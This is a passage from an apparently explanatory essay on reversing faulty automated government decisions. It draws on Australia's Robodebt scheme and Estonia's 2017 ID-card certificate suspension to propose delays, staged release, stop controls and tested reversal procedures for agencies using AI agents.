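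Repayment has also been slow and incomplete. About 125,000 people registered for the new compensation, less than a third of the number who faced unlawful debts. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who missed the registration deadline cannot receive a payment, and individual payments should begin in mid-2028. Somebody who received a demand in 2015 could therefore wait 13 years. No payment can reverse the worst harm. The judge referred to many documented deaths connected to the debts, and the settlement includes a category for bereaved people who became ill as a result.

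Robodebt complicates the idea that law limits where software can act. The method was unlawful from the start, but an existing data link and a determined government were enough to run it for more than four years. The law eventually determined who had to pay. The link was also part of the problem, because it made the tax figures so easy to use that officials stopped checking whether the figures showed what the law required them to establish.

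### Suspending 760,000 identity cards

Estonia handled a cancellation on a similar scale much better in 2017. On 30 August an international team of researchers told RIA of a flaw in the chips of about 800,000 Estonian identity cards. Somebody with enough computing power could have worked out a card's secret key from its public key and impersonated the owner.

According to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), engineers responded with a software update that let people renew their certificates on their own computers or at a police service point. Updating began on 31 October and immediately ran into technical problems. On 3 November, 65 days after the warning, the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. Police service points stayed open longer, and officials set up temporary ones in shopping centres.

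By the end of March 2018, owners had renewed 494,000 cards, 95% of those in electronic use. The police revoked the certificates of nearly 300,000 others on 1 April, according to RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). RIA knew of nobody whose digital identity had been misused through the flaw.

Estonia had built two of the necessary tools before it needed them. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) credits the country's ability to update cards remotely and to suspend certificates when other countries had to revoke theirs. A suspended card works again once its owner has updated it. Estonia was also lucky that the cards' built-in software included other encryption methods that engineers could switch to.

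People with Mobile-ID could keep using online services throughout, but only 160,000 people had it by December. RIA admits that going back to handwritten signatures and face-to-face checks was no longer acceptable for most of the nearly 5,000 services that used the card.

The suspension did not cast doubt on everything people had already signed. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* explains that Estonia had always timestamped legally binding digital signatures, so it was possible to show that somebody had signed before the flaw became known. An agency that suspends a group of agents will also need to distinguish the claims they submitted before a fault appeared from later ones, because the earlier claims should stay valid.

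Estonia's planned agent code would not make it easy to suspend one faulty version of an AI model. Suppose 200,000 parents use a new version that starts entering wrong dates of birth. An agency that had only the parents' codes would have to block every parent's agent or none. To suspend just the faulty version, the agency needs each request to include the model and version in a form it can trust. Parents must also be able to log in themselves while their agents are blocked.

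Suspension prevents new mistakes but does not undo earlier ones. Estonia was lucky that, as far as RIA knows, nobody had used the flaw and there were no forged signatures to undo.

### What an agency should have ready

Reversing a decision takes a lot of work even when it succeeds, so an agency should first try to keep wrong decisions from taking effect. It can do so by delaying them, and Estonian law already lets an authority set a later date for a decision to enter into force. If awards at the smaller agency took effect after five working days, the agency could cancel the wrong ones still waiting when it found the fault. It would then have about 25 to reverse (500 × 0.005 × 10) instead of 38.

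*Tracking State Footprints* (2026), a paper on how agents can make reliable changes, proposes building such delays into the receiving systems. An agent's change would be tentative by default and take effect only after confirmation, unless the system had a way to compensate for it. The system could also check that the facts the agent read had not changed. If a family moved after the agent read their address but before the award, the change would fail. The paper leaves open how long a tentative change should last. If it expires too soon, a parent waiting for a hospital certificate loses the claim.

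Staged release reduces the number of decisions exposed to errors in a new version of an agent. An agency could limit the new version to 40 decisions a day and have officials review all of them. After 15 days, they would have reviewed about 600 decisions and could expect to find three wrong ones, compared with 38 if the new version had handled 500 a day. Robodebt also began with a pilot and a limited release, but these did not protect anyone, because the government increased the volume without settling whether the method was lawful. Each stage therefore needs a condition for moving to the next, and someone outside the project who can refuse the move.

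The same person, or another with no stake in the project's success, should be able to stop the agent. The stop control has to halt the AI model along with any queued payments, letters at the printer, and decisions that other agencies are about to collect. The agency also needs enough staff to handle urgent cases by hand while the agent is off, or managers will delay using the control.

An agency should test its reversal procedure before relying on it. It could put 38 invented awards through a test copy of its systems, reverse them all, and measure how long it takes to correct every connected registry. *Tracking State Footprints* suggests giving each task an identifier that every system passes on, so that staff can find all the effects of one award. The test should include a difficult case, such as a housing office that does not answer or a parent who has spent the money. If the reversals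 take six weeks, the agency should not yet let the agent make 20,000 decisions a day.

People also need to hear about a decision in time to contest it. The Telangana families lost their food cards without notice. In Estonia, a decision must explain how to challenge it, and the person normally has 30 days to do so from when they learned of the decision or should have. The authority that hears the challenge can suspend the decision while it considers the case. It usually has ten days to rule and can extend that by up to 30 days.

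The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended similar protections for automated decisions, including a clear path to review, a plain explanation of the process, and published rules that independent experts can examine. It also advised the welfare agency not to collect a debt while the person disputes it, unless a law expressly allows it. Under that rule, many people could have kept their money while a tribunal reviewed the income averaging.

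The inquiry also wanted the agency to identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues and bring them to senior officials. An agency that uses agents could go further and let successful appeals trigger the stop control. For instance, if three parents won on the same ground within a month, the agent would stop making decisions of that type until an official had checked the others. The threshold should depend on the number of decisions, because three successful appeals out of 500 are more alarming than three out of 400,000.
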